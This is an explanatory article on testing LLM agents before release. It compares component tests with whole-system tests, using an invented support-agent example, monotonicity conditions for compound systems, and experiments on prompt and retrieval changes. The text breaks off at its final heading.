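# Testing LLM agents before release: whole-system tests and component tests

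## What changes in an agent and what each kind of test measures

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up an order or issue a refund. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model selects an action based on the state of the task, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the model selects the next action. Companies use agents to write software, analyse data and answer customers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a system of two parts, the model and a harness, and uses "harness" only for the machinery that runs the loop. A wider definition is more suitable for testing, in which the harness is everything in the agent except the model: prompts, retrieval, tools, routing, memory and the code that joins them.

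An agent's performance depends a good deal on its harness. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected the public scores of Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The model completed 58.0% of the tasks in one harness and 79.8% in another. Harnesses also change fast. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source coding agents, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Any of those releases can cause a regression, meaning that the new version does worse at something the old version did acceptably.

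### The parts that teams change

The example here is an invented online shop whose customers write to a support agent about late parcels and faulty goods. The agent can look up an order, search the shop's policies, refund up to $100, or pass the customer to a member of staff.

The agent's prompts are the instructions that the model receives with every request, such as its role, its tone and the rules on refunds. A typical change adds one sentence, such as an instruction to keep replies under a hundred words. Retrieval finds passages in the shop's help pages and policies and adds them to the model's input. A team might change the retriever, which does this search, from one that matches keywords to one that matches meaning. Tools are the functions that the model can call, such as the order lookup. The model picks a tool based on its written description, so rewording the refund tool's description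 may change how often refunds happen, even if the refund code stays the same.

Routing determines which model, specialised sub-agent or member of staff handles a request. A common change is to send short questions to a cheaper model. Memory is what the agent keeps from earlier steps and conversations. A team might store a summary of a long conversation instead of the full text to save money, since model providers charge by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) proposes testing this kind of change by varying how the agent stores a failed tool result and checking what it then writes in its final report.

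Companies also swap the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, by Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services (2026), calls for fresh tests after any change to the prompt, documents, tools or model.

Suppose the shop replaces only its retriever. The current version is the baseline, and the version with the new retriever is the candidate.

### Testing the retriever alone

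A component is one separable part of the agent, and a component test feeds that part fixed inputs and scores its output. To test the retriever, the shop's staff collect 400 customer questions and mark the passage that answers each one. The score is the share of questions for which that passage appears in the first five results. The old retriever might score 82% and the new one 91%. Once the staff have marked the passages, the test takes seconds and gives the same result every time.

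Other components allow similar tests. Kohl and colleagues suggest writing a record to memory and reading it back, trying to open another user's memory, or adding a document to the knowledge base and checking that a query returns it. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes tests for a working agent that takes food and drink orders. Every change to the code triggers 225 component cases, which run in 2.39 seconds and use no tokens because they don't call a model. If the pass rate for any part drops below its recorded level, the change cannot be merged.

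Zhang and colleagues call their suite a "drift detector". If every test passes, the parts still behave as recorded, but the recorded behaviour could be wrong. This kind of test suits changes that shouldn't affect behaviour, such as tidying the code. A new retriever should return different passages, so the shop has to score it against its staff's labels rather than the old retriever's output.

The method works less well for prompts because a prompt has no output until a model reads it. Even a narrow test of a prompt therefore needs model calls, which cost money and can return different outputs from run to run.

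### Testing the complete agent

A whole-system test runs the complete agent on a task and scores the outcome. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome from what the agent says about it. For example, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A run is one attempt by one agent version at one task (Anthropic calls this a trial). A grader decides whether the run succeeded, and can be code, a person, or another language model. Engineers call a language model used this way an LLM judge.

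The guide includes a sample task, scored by several graders, in which an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another check confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. An LLM judge rates empathy and clarity, and the conversation has to end within ten turns.

The shop writes 200 tasks of this kind, with a second language model playing the customer, and each version attempts each task once. The baseline succeeds on 148 and the candidate on 142. A paired comparison, which compares the two versions' results on each task, shows that the candidate failed 14 tasks on which the baseline succeeded and succeeded on 8 that the baseline failed. Either the better retriever has made the agent slightly worse or the difference is due to chance, since a gap of six tasks in 200 could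 easily disappear in a second set of runs.

Such tests are slow. A live conversation with Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent took a median of 73 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 192. At 73 seconds each, the shop's 400 runs would take about eight hours one after another. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, for which one pass through a benchmark of 519 questions takes about three hours. Its data cover 574 passes over 52 days, or about eleven a day. Shorter versions of the benchmark help. With 200 questions, the best method estimated the pass rate on all 519 to within 1.03 percentage points on average. However, the study did not measure how often a shortened benchmark would have changed a release decision, and an average error of one point matters when the regression in question is three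 points.

Graders can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, where one grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95% after its staff fixed the test's faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness.

### Checking the steps in between

Every run produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. For example, an agent can refund the right customer but skip the identity check, and a grader that examines only the final database would pass that run.

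Some trajectory checks replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns scripted replies. In an example from Kohl and colleagues, a user asks for events in Munich, the mock replies with a request for the event-search tool, and the test confirms that the agent called the tool with the right city. This is quick and repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the real model would have asked for that tool. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two Google engineers, describes a test that uses the real model. The test asks the agent about the weather in Mountain View and checks that it searched the web. OpenAI offers developers a similar service that grades the recorded steps of many runs to show why an agent succeeds or fails.

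Developers and researchers disagree about how strict such checks should be. Kohl and colleagues require their incident-diagnosis agent to study a cloud system's architecture before it reads the error logs, because many services produce the same error messages. Anthropic found fixed sequences of tool calls too rigid, since agents often reach a correct result by a route the test's writers had not foreseen. Mullen and Gunderman favor strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution and looser checks for complex ones. This seems sensible for the shop too, where the agent must do the identity check but can run the searches in any order.

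In the shop's case the trajectories hold the explanation. The table gives the results of all three tests, with invented figures throughout.

| Test | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Component: right passage among the first five results, 400 questions | 82% | 91% |
| Trajectory: order lookup used the right order number, 200 runs | 194 | 185 |
| Whole system: task succeeded, 200 runs | 148 | 142 |

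The new retriever returns longer passages. They fill up the model's input, so the harness drops the oldest messages, including the one with the customer's order number. Engineers call it an interaction when the effect of changing one component depends on the state of another. With more room in the model's input, the same retriever might well have improved the agent.

### From a code change to full release

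The release decision depends on whether the candidate is at least as good for users as the baseline, which is the version in use. An agent that fails a quarter of its tasks may therefore be fit for release if its predecessor fails as many. The retriever's 91% measures only passage retrieval. The agent's 142 successes in 200 tasks are a closer measure of how well it serves users, but they depend on the tasks the shop's staff wrote and the particular graders used. A large fall in one narrow ability, such as handling refunds on gift cards, can also barely change the overall score, a problem called masking.

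Teams therefore test in stages, starting with the fastest tests. On each code change, component tests and mocked trajectory checks run within seconds or minutes, and a failure blocks the change. Overnight or before a release, the team compares the candidate with the baseline in offline whole-system tests. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, then calls for a shadow run, in which the candidate processes copies of real requests and the team records its outputs without using them. (The shop would have to connect its candidate to a dummy refund tool.) The next stage is a staged rollout. The team sends a small share of traffic, the canary, to the candidate and widens the share only if agreed measures such as the complaint rate hold, before moving to full release. Companies with enough traffic can also run an A/B test, a live experiment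 that assigns users at random to the baseline or the candidate. Anthropic estimates that a clear result takes days or weeks. At every stage that affects users, the team must be able to switch back to the baseline, and AWS warns that teams that never rehearse the switch discover missing permissions and mismatched versions during an incident.

### How much should rest on complete runs?

Some engineers and researchers hold that only complete runs can justify a release. The basic reason, according to Huo and colleagues, is that an agent's correctness often depends on how its tools, memory and outside services work together over a full task. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* adds that tests of an LLM alone cannot establish how every agent built on it will behave. The best evidence comes from Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the coding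 agent Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks, twice each. The project had more than 300 automated tests, and its releases passed the automated checks. Yet one of those releases raised token use by 182%, and in another the share of bugs fixed fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

The second of those figures is weaker than it looks. It rests on about a hundred runs per release, so the fall may be due to chance, which is a much less likely explanation for the jump in token use. Ben Sghaier and colleagues trace the fall to the code that translates the model's tool requests, but other changes shipped in the same release. The project's tests checked that the software functioned, and none measured how well the agent did its job. Ordinary software tests clearly missed these regressions, but it is harder to say whether good component tests would have missed them too.

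The opposing view is that complete runs are too slow and too noisy for checking daily changes, and that they reveal too little about causes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues' 3,500 runs took several weeks of computation, on a project that ships ten releases a week. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of the configurations they tried, rerunning an identical agent changed whether it finished at all, and Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a code change on a single run. They also describe teams that watch a benchmark score move by a few points and "have no idea why it changed". Finding the faulty part may then require ablation experiments, which remove or replace parts one at a time. Gorinova and colleagues observe that these make an already slow process slower. Kohl and colleagues report quicker diagnosis from component and trajectory tests, but acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative.

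The two camps make similar recommendations. Zhang and colleagues, who make the strongest case for component tests, still write that outcome success "remains the metric that matters to a user". Gorinova and colleagues recommend both kinds of test, as does *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which recommends complete runs for judging overall quality and component tests for deciding where to spend effort. The camps differ mainly over which result may settle a decision by itself. Letting a failed component test block a change is easy to accept, since a false alarm only delays the change. Letting a passed component test send a change to users without a complete run is much riskier, and is reasonable only where component scores reliably predict how the whole agent will do. They did not in the shop example, where the retriever gained nine points while the agent lost three.

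## When good components make a good system, and when they do not

A component score can mislead, as the shop's did. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) sets out assumptions under which component scores would not mislead. The paper is about choosing a language model for each call, or module, in a system that makes several. Ten models and six modules allow a million combinations, so the researchers choose a model for one module at a time, using that module's own score. This is safe under much the same conditions as releasing a new component because it passed its component test.

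### The monotonicity condition

Let f stand for one choice of models for all the modules, and z for a task. The system's result p(f, z) is 1 if it succeeds on the task and 0 if it fails, and p_i(f, z) measures how well module i does its own job on that task. Chen and colleagues assume that

p(f, z) = h(p_1(f, z), …, p_L(f, z)), where h is an increasing function.

In words, the system's result depends only on how well its L modules do their jobs, and better module scores never make it worse. This rules out anything else affecting the result, such as the length of the passages a retriever returns. It also rules out errors that cancel each other, because correcting only one would make the result worse.

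Now write f[i→k] for the choice f with model k placed in module i, and let f′ be any other choice. Chen and colleagues call a module's score intra-monotone if

p_i(f[i→k], z) ≥ p_i(f[i→k′], z) implies p_i(f′[i→k], z) ≥ p_i(f′[i→k′], z).

The ranking of models for one module is then the same whatever the other modules use. There can be no retriever that beats its rival on customers' own wording and loses to it once another module rewrites the questions. The scores are inter-monotone if

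p_i(f[i→k], z) > p_i(f[i→k′], z) implies p_j(f′[i→k], z) ≥ p_j(f′[i→k′], z) for every module j.

This means that improving one module never harms another. It rules out, for example, a retriever that finds the right document more often but returns it in a form the model processes less well.

If all this holds, a component test is enough. Suppose the new retriever beats the old one on some task in its own test. It then does at least as well as the old one inside the agent, because rankings don't depend on the surrounding modules. No other module does worse, so h cannot fall, and we know without running the agent that its result is at least as good as before. Chen and colleagues prove a related result, that their search finds the best overall choice of models for the training tasks in one pass through the modules if each task has a single best choice.

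The guarantee holds only task by task, while component tests report averages. A retriever that rises from 82% to 91% may have gained 15% of the questions and lost 6%, and the guarantee does not cover the questions it lost. It also does not cover ties. If both retrievers find the right document, the retrieval score stays the same, and the inter-monotone rule allows the other modules to get worse. With two good retrievers, most questions are ties, so a release decision needs the rule to cover them too.

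Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't always hold in practice. Even the function h may not exist. In *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) twice asked GPT-4 to have the image generator DALL-E draw three pictures of a cat getting angrier. Both times, GPT-4 wrote three prompts describing an increasingly angry cat, and DALL-E drew what each prompt described, but only one set of pictures showed a clear progression. If both modules get full marks both times and the system succeeds only once, no function of those marks can give both results. A developer could add a score for how well the three prompts work as a series, but would probably think of it only after seeing the pictures.

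### A better retriever and a worse agent

An example with invented figures shows how the condition fails. An agent answers questions from a company's documents and cannot answer without the right document. Its success rate is therefore the share of questions for which the retriever finds that document, multiplied by the share of those that the model answers correctly. The old retriever finds the document for 80% of questions, and the model answers 90% of those correctly.

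0.80 × 0.90 = 72.0%

The new retriever returns longer passages. It finds the right document for 88% of questions, but the relevant sentence is now surrounded by more irrelevant text, and the share of correct answers when the right document is found falls to 78%.

0.88 × 0.78 = 68.6%

The retriever gains eight points on its component test, but the agent's score falls by 3.4 points. To break even, the model would have had to answer 81.8% correctly (72.0 divided by 88), so the retriever could lower the model's accuracy by about eight points at most without lowering the agent's score.

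A component test of the answering step might not help either. Suppose the team tests that step on passages it saved from the old retriever. The model still scores 90%, so both components pass. Multiplying their scores gives an expected success rate of 79.2%, which is more than ten points too high.

### Interactions between two changes

Call the baseline's success rate S_0. Let S_A and S_B be the rates with change A alone and change B alone, and S_AB the rate with both. The interaction of the two changes is

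I = (S_AB − S_0) − [(S_A − S_0) + (S_B − S_0)],

which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. If I is zero, a team can test the changes separately and add up the results. The table works two invented cases, in percentages and percentage points.

| Changes | S_0 | S_A | S_B | S_AB | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retrieve twice as many passages. B: keep the full conversation instead of a summary | 70.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 69.0 | −8.0 |
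| A: the retriever with longer passages from the calculation above. B: a model that copes better with long input | 72.0 | 68.6 | 72.8 | 79.2 | +9.8 |

In the negative case, A adds four points and B adds three, so the team expects 77%. Together they overfill the model's input, as the shop's new retriever did, and success falls to 69%, one point below the baseline. The interaction is −1 − (4 + 3) = −8 points. Each change would have passed a whole-system test on its own, so whole-system tests don't protect against this problem if the team tests changes one at a time and ships several together.

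In the positive case, the new model answers 91% correctly from the old passages and 90% from the longer ones. Changing only the retriever lowers system accuracy by 3.4 points, changing only the model raises it by 0.8, and changing both raises it by 7.2. The interaction is 7.2 − (−3.4 + 0.8) = 9.8 points. A team that judged each change separately would reject the retriever, see little reason to pay for the model, and miss most of the available improvement.

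Chen and colleagues found an extreme case of this. Their two-module system had to locate one entry in a table of 200 and then solve the sum in it. With GPT-4o mini in both modules, it answered nothing correctly, and swapping the model in only one module did not help. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet locating the entry and Gemini 1.5 Pro solving the sum, it answered everything correctly. A developer swapping one model at a time could not have found this pair from whole-system scores, but could have found it from separate scores for each module. The result is a good argument for component tests, although few real agents will show one so extreme, because the task was synthetic and each sum included a comparison (whether 10.9 is greater than 10.11) that some of the models got wrong.

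Components can interact without breaking the monotonicity condition. When success is the product of two rates, improving both always gives slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. For example, if one rate rises by eight percentage points and the other by five, the interaction adds 0.4 points. Relying on a component score becomes dangerous when a better component helps the system in one setting and harms it in another.

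### Changed inputs

An effect can reverse when a change to one part alters the inputs that later parts receive. In the retrieval example, the saved passages were a fair test of the answering step until the retriever changed. After that, they no longer resembled the passages the model would read. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, separates the inputs that a program sends to a component from those that it never sends. He warns that when another developer replaces one part of a system, earlier testing of the rest may stop being adequate, and the testers may not know.

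Later parts may also have come to depend on the earlier part's mistakes. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for what it saw, a language model wrote candidate captions from the list, and a reranker picked one. The researchers paid people to correct each step's output, then ran the remaining steps on the corrected version. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead. Across 1,000 photographs, correcting the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference is seven captions and may be chance, but even perfect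 corrections brought no gain. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, suspect a similar dependence in LLM agents, after they added correction examples to the router and two of three agents got worse.

Retraining the later part on its new inputs does not always solve the problem, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail*. They use the term "self-defeating improvement" for a change that improves one model's own test score but makes a later model worse, even after the later model is retrained. In their self-driving car example, one model estimates distances from a pair of images, and other models use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A new distance model cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the precision of car detection fell from 39.9 to 38.8. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of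 the cars were.

The pedestrian results are more surprising. Wu and colleagues scored detection only within 20 metres, where the new distance estimates were better, yet precision fell from 34.4 to 27.6. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised precision from 30.5 to 34.2. The same improvement therefore lowered or raised precision depending on how another component had been trained, and the two effects differed by about ten points. It is unclear how general this is, because a second detector design showed almost no change on the same measure in the first experiment.

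Component scores could still be useful under a weaker condition than monotonicity. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains a scoring model for each component so that, of two outputs for the same input, the one with the higher score leads to a final result at least as good on average. This has to hold only for the current system, and it stops holding when the system changes, because the same output from an earlier component may now lead to a different result, and later components receive inputs that their scoring models were not trained on. The method therefore updates the scores after each change. It also accepts a change only if the complete system does better on a small set of validation tasks, so even this method relies on complete runs for the final decision.

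### Early actions and later states

In an agent, unlike in a fixed pipeline, a changed output can affect which steps follow as well as what happens in them. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the wrong order. It reads the wrong delivery date and tells the customer that the parcel isn't late, and the customer writes back angrily. The agent now has to answer a message that the customer would not have sent after a correct lookup. If it has already issued a refund on the wrong order, a later step can't simply take the money back.

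A component test of the refund step avoids all this because it starts from a prepared state. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) uses both kinds of set-up to test agents on awkward tools. In one, the agent receives a correct conversation history and faces a single difficulty, so the effect of each difficulty can be seen separately. In the other, difficulties accumulate over many turns of conversation.

A small drop in a component test can mean a much larger drop in a whole-system test. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent gets each step right 98% of the time when all the earlier steps were right, and it never recovers from a mistake. It completes 0.98 to the power of 10, or 81.7%, of its tasks. If a change lowers the rate per step to 96%, it completes 66.5%, so a loss of two points per step causes a loss of 15 points in completed tasks. Real agents sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which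 makes the true completion rate higher. A component test that always supplies a correct history cannot measure this recovery, because it contains no earlier mistakes to correct.

### Masking

Whole-system tests have the opposite weakness, masking. An overall success rate is an average over kinds of task, weighted by how common each kind is. If a change affects only one kind, then

fall in the overall score = share of affected cases × fall within those cases.

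If 5% of the shop's requests concern gift cards and the agent's success rate on them falls by 60 points, the overall score falls by 0.05 × 60 = 3 points. In a test of 200 tasks, ten would concern gift cards, and the agent might go from nine successes to three. That difference of six tasks is the same gap that the shop could not tell from chance. A gain of 3.2 points on the other 95% of tasks would hide the drop completely, leaving the total where it was. A shop with 100,000 requests a month would still fail 3,000 more gift-card requests each month.

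The weights come from the test set, which may not match real use. If only two of the 200 tasks concern gift cards, the same collapse lowers the expected score by 0.6 points. Separate scores for each kind of task help, but ten tasks are too few to detect anything except a very large fall, and someone must first think to score gift cards separately. A component test with 200 gift-card questions would reveal the problem at once if the fault lay in that component. Component averages can also hide failures. The distance model in *Fixes That Fail* had a better average but worse estimates at long range.

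*Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which over 66% of agent studies relied almost entirely on overall accuracy or success rates.

### What theory can settle

Theory is enough to show that passing component tests does not guarantee passing whole-system tests, or vice versa. In the retrieval example, the component test passes but the agent gets worse. In the gift-card example, the overall score holds steady while one ability collapses.

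Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, made a similar point about ordinary programs. Tests are adequate if they are enough to justify stopping, and she proposed axioms that any sensible standard of adequacy should meet. Under her antidecomposition axiom, tests can be adequate for a program but inadequate for one of its parts. In her example, a program only ever gives its sorting routine data that is already in order, so no test of the program makes the routine sort anything. If a later version sends the routine unsorted data, the earlier tests provide no evidence that it will work. Under her anticomposition axiom, tests can also be adequate for each of two parts but not for the two joined together, because joining them adds complexity and interactions.

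Rosenblum points out that these axioms describe only the worst case. They show that such programs exist, but not how common they are. If a system's components hardly interact, its team could rely on component tests for most changes and rarely regret it.

The interactions in a given system have to be measured to know how large they are, and the results so far vary enormously. In the captioning system, Nushi and colleagues found that correcting the three steps separately raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, or 27.5 in total. Correcting all three together raised it by 29.1 points, so the sum of the separate effects would have predicted the combined effect well. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures the accuracy that chains of model calls lose when later calls cannot see the original problem. For one model, two changes to the wording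 of a single instruction increased that loss by 2.5 and 7.0 points separately and by 32.0 points together. That is an interaction of 22.5 points, but the average interaction over nine models was only 5.5.

Such measurements are still scarce for agents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent research, concludes that the coupling between modules "remains unstudied", which is a little too strong given the experiments above. The measurements are scarce partly because they require testing many versions of the agent. Measuring one interaction takes four versions, and covering every combination of five optional parts takes 32. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32, and in its first sweep every version that added other parts to tool use scored below tool use alone.

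## Experiments that change prompts or retrieval

Prompts and search settings are among the easiest parts of an agent to change because editing them requires no new code. Three experiments from 2026, two of them on prompts, measured how such changes affect the rest of a system.

### An irrelevant entry in a shared file

If the shop added a paragraph about gift wrapping to its agent's prompt, few people would think of rerunning the tests for late parcels. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) tried a similar edit on career-ops, an open-source agent that scores job advertisements for a job seeker. The agent's rules are in text files, and ordinary code handles only input and output. One shared file contains a table that links job types to keywords. Lin and Liu added a row for "Professional Chef" and a note on judging culinary jobs, although none of their 12 job descriptions involved cooking.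 The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored from 1 to 5 how well the candidate's background matched each job.

For comparison, they also tested one version that added a separate 200-line module for evaluating recipes and another that kept the same rules but changed their headings and order. Each version, including the unchanged agent, scored each job description three times, for a total of 144 runs.

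| Change | Average score | Difference from baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | | |
| Recipe module added | 2.69 | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Chef row added to the shared table | 2.89 | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Headings and order changed | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Each interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Only the chef row's interval excludes zero. The score rose for 8 of the 12 jobs. None of the changes altered a recommendation, so a test that checked only recommendations would have passed all three.

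### Why prompt files are not isolated

A function in an ordinary program normally works only with the data that other code passes to it. Prompt files have no such boundary. The harness joins them into one text, and the model processes that text as a single sequence of tokens. In a transformer, the design behind most LLMs, a step called attention updates each token using the tokens before it. In the standard form, the weight that token i gives to token j is

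a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),

where s_ij is a learned measure of how relevant j is to i, and the sum runs over token i and all the tokens before it. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets some weight. The weights add up to one, so a new paragraph takes a little weight from everything else. A heading such as "Rules for refunds" can affect the weights, because models learn from text in which headings separate topics, but it cannot block attention between one section and another.

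This mechanism explains why an edit can leak into unrelated behaviour, but not how much it will. A model may give the chef row so little weight that its output stays the same, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that the mechanism alone doesn't prove leakage in any particular agent. They also cite earlier experiments in which models recalled facts less accurately as the amount of interfering text increased, and in which changing only the format shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

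### How strong the prompt evidence is

The chef result is fragile. Lin and Liu report an effect size of 0.63, which is the average difference divided by its spread across the 12 jobs. This corresponds to a t statistic of 2.18 (0.63 × √12), and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about 5% of the time. That is borderline for a single comparison, and the experiment made three. Lin and Liu calculated their interval by bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and tends to give intervals that are too narrow with only 12 cases. The textbook formula gives an interval from just below zero to 0.34. They also announce a second set of tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, but give no results.

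They chose the match score as their main outcome in advance, so they could not pick whichever of the agent's several scores happened to move. However, they chose it because it depends most directly on the table they edited. The experiment therefore suggests that an entry irrelevant to the jobs, like the chef row, can shift the agent's judgement when it is in a table the agent consults. The recipe module is a better test of whether unrelated text matters, and it had no detectable effect.

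The intervals for the two comparison changes are too wide to rule out added length and format as causes, though Lin and Liu argue that the changes do so. The interval for headings and order extends to a fall of 0.25, which is larger than the rise from the chef row.

The unchanged recommendations are weak evidence too. If a recommendation depended only on this score, with a cut-off near the average, a rise of 0.17 would move about 6% of jobs over the cut-off, which is less than one job out of 12. This estimate assumes that the scores, which have a standard deviation of about 1.2, follow a bell curve. The same rise would change many recommendations for an agent that scores thousands of jobs, though fewer than 6% if other scores also count.

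Despite its weaknesses, the experiment shows a gap in how developers test prompts. Lin and Liu compared career-ops with three other open-source agents and found that none of the four had automated tests of how its prompts affect behaviour. The agents' existing checks covered things like whether a template produced valid text. A large project has too many pairs of modules to check them all. OpenClaw, an agent with more than 10,000 user-written add-on skills, has over 50 million possible pairs. Lin and Liu suggest testing a sample that favours pairs on similar subjects.

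### Generic rules and small models

A prompt edit can do harm even when its instructions are sensible. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three suites of 30 cases each. One suite tested data extraction in a strict format, another checked citations and content in answers based on supplied documents, and the third checked whether the model followed instructions.

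Prompts that stated the required output more firmly improved extraction for both models. Adding generic rules lowered citation scores in several conditions. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 passed 26 of 30 citation cases before the rules were added to the user's message and 9 of 30 afterwards. A team that tested its new prompts only on extraction would have missed these drops in citation scores.

The fall from 26 to 9 passing cases out of 30 is the largest in the study. The cases were expanded from a smaller handwritten set, so similar ones may have failed together, but the drop is still far too large to attribute to chance. Its effect on users is less clear because the suite checked citations as well as content, and some failures may have been correct answers that lacked the required reference.

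Both models date from 2024 and are far smaller than those behind the leading commercial agents. Larger models usually cope better with several instructions at once, so a fall this large would be surprising in one of them. Adding to a prompt can still harm agents built on larger models, as happened when a line added to the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made it perform worse. The results apply most directly to agents that still use small models. If the shop sends short questions to a small, cheap model, it should test a new prompt on that model as well as on the large one.

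### A factorial experiment on retrieval

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved passages. The experiment varied eight stages of this process.

| Stage | What it does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Splits documents into passages | 4 |
| Enrichment | Adds summaries or context to the passages before indexing | 4 |
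| Embedding | Turns text into lists of numbers, so that the system can compare meanings | 4 |
| Query augmentation | Rewrites or expands the question before the search | 5 |
| Retrieval | Searches by meaning alone, or by meaning and keywords | 3 |
| Reranking | Puts the passages found into a better order | 4 |
| Compression | Shortens the text given to the model | 2 |
| Agentic gate | Checks the passages or draft answers, and may search again | 4 |

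These options allow 30,720 combinations, and Levy and colleagues estimated that running them all would cost about $600,000. They selected 242 with a D-optimal design, a method for choosing the most informative experiments that a budget allows. The method represents each combination as a row of a matrix X. One column is a constant, 22 columns represent the separate choices and 209 represent pairs of choices, so there are 232 effects to estimate. A computer starts with a random set of 242 rows and keeps swapping rows as long as this increases

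det(XᵀX).

A larger determinant means less uncertainty about all the effects taken together. For example, if the new embedding model and the new reranker were only tested together, nobody could tell their effects apart, and the determinant would be zero.

Levy and colleagues completed 167 of the 242 runs. They dropped 63 that used GraphRAG, a method that indexes documents as a network of linked names and things, because in a small test it hadn't improved retrieval and had about doubled the delay. Another 12 failed. Even without GraphRAG, there are 212 effects to estimate, more than 167 runs can determine. The researchers therefore based their main argument on a simpler comparison between the gain predicted by adding up separate improvements and the gain the combined system delivered.

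They also cut the number of test questions from a planned 2,300 for each combination to 93 for scoring retrieval and 56 for scoring complete answers.

### How NDCG@10 scores a search

The retrieval score in this study is NDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It rewards a search for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results:

DCG@10 = Σ rel_i / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 10,

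where rel_i is the relevance of the document in position i. Dividing by the DCG@10 of the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1.

If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 if it is missing from the top ten. If two documents are equally relevant and come first and fourth, the sum is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best possible sum is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 1.43 / 1.63 = 0.88.

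NDCG@10 is a component score. It is much higher when the right passage is ranked first than when it is ranked fourth, but a model that reads all ten passages may do just as well in either case.

### Predicted and delivered gains

The framework's default pipeline scored 0.412. Levy and colleagues changed one feature at a time and found three large gains. Adding a reranker raised the score by 0.084. Attaching the first 100 tokens of a document to each of its passages raised it by 0.062. Switching off MMR, a filter that ranks passages lower if they resemble ones already chosen, raised it by 0.046.

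Predicted gain: 0.084 + 0.062 + 0.046 = 0.192, or 46.6% of 0.412

Delivered gain: 0.483 − 0.412 = 0.071, or 17.2%

The combined pipeline, called Balanced, improved retrieval by 63% less than predicted. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%, so Balanced's shortfall was larger than most. All 17 combinations still improved retrieval, but a team that shipped them based on the predictions would have expected larger gains than it got.

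The 72% shortfall comes from adding two more gains to the prediction, one from combining keyword search with search by meaning and one from searching with a hypothetical answer that a model writes first. That figure may be too high because the paper's description of the stock pipeline already includes the combined search. Without that gain, the shortfall would be 67%.

Levy and colleagues explain that adding a reranker and switching off MMR together gain less than the sum of their separate gains because the reranker already does some of the filtering that switching off MMR improves. They also found that the benefit of a reranker depended on the embedding model, probably because a good first search leaves less to correct. For the shop, a better retriever could therefore make an existing reranker hardly worth running.

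### What the 63% includes

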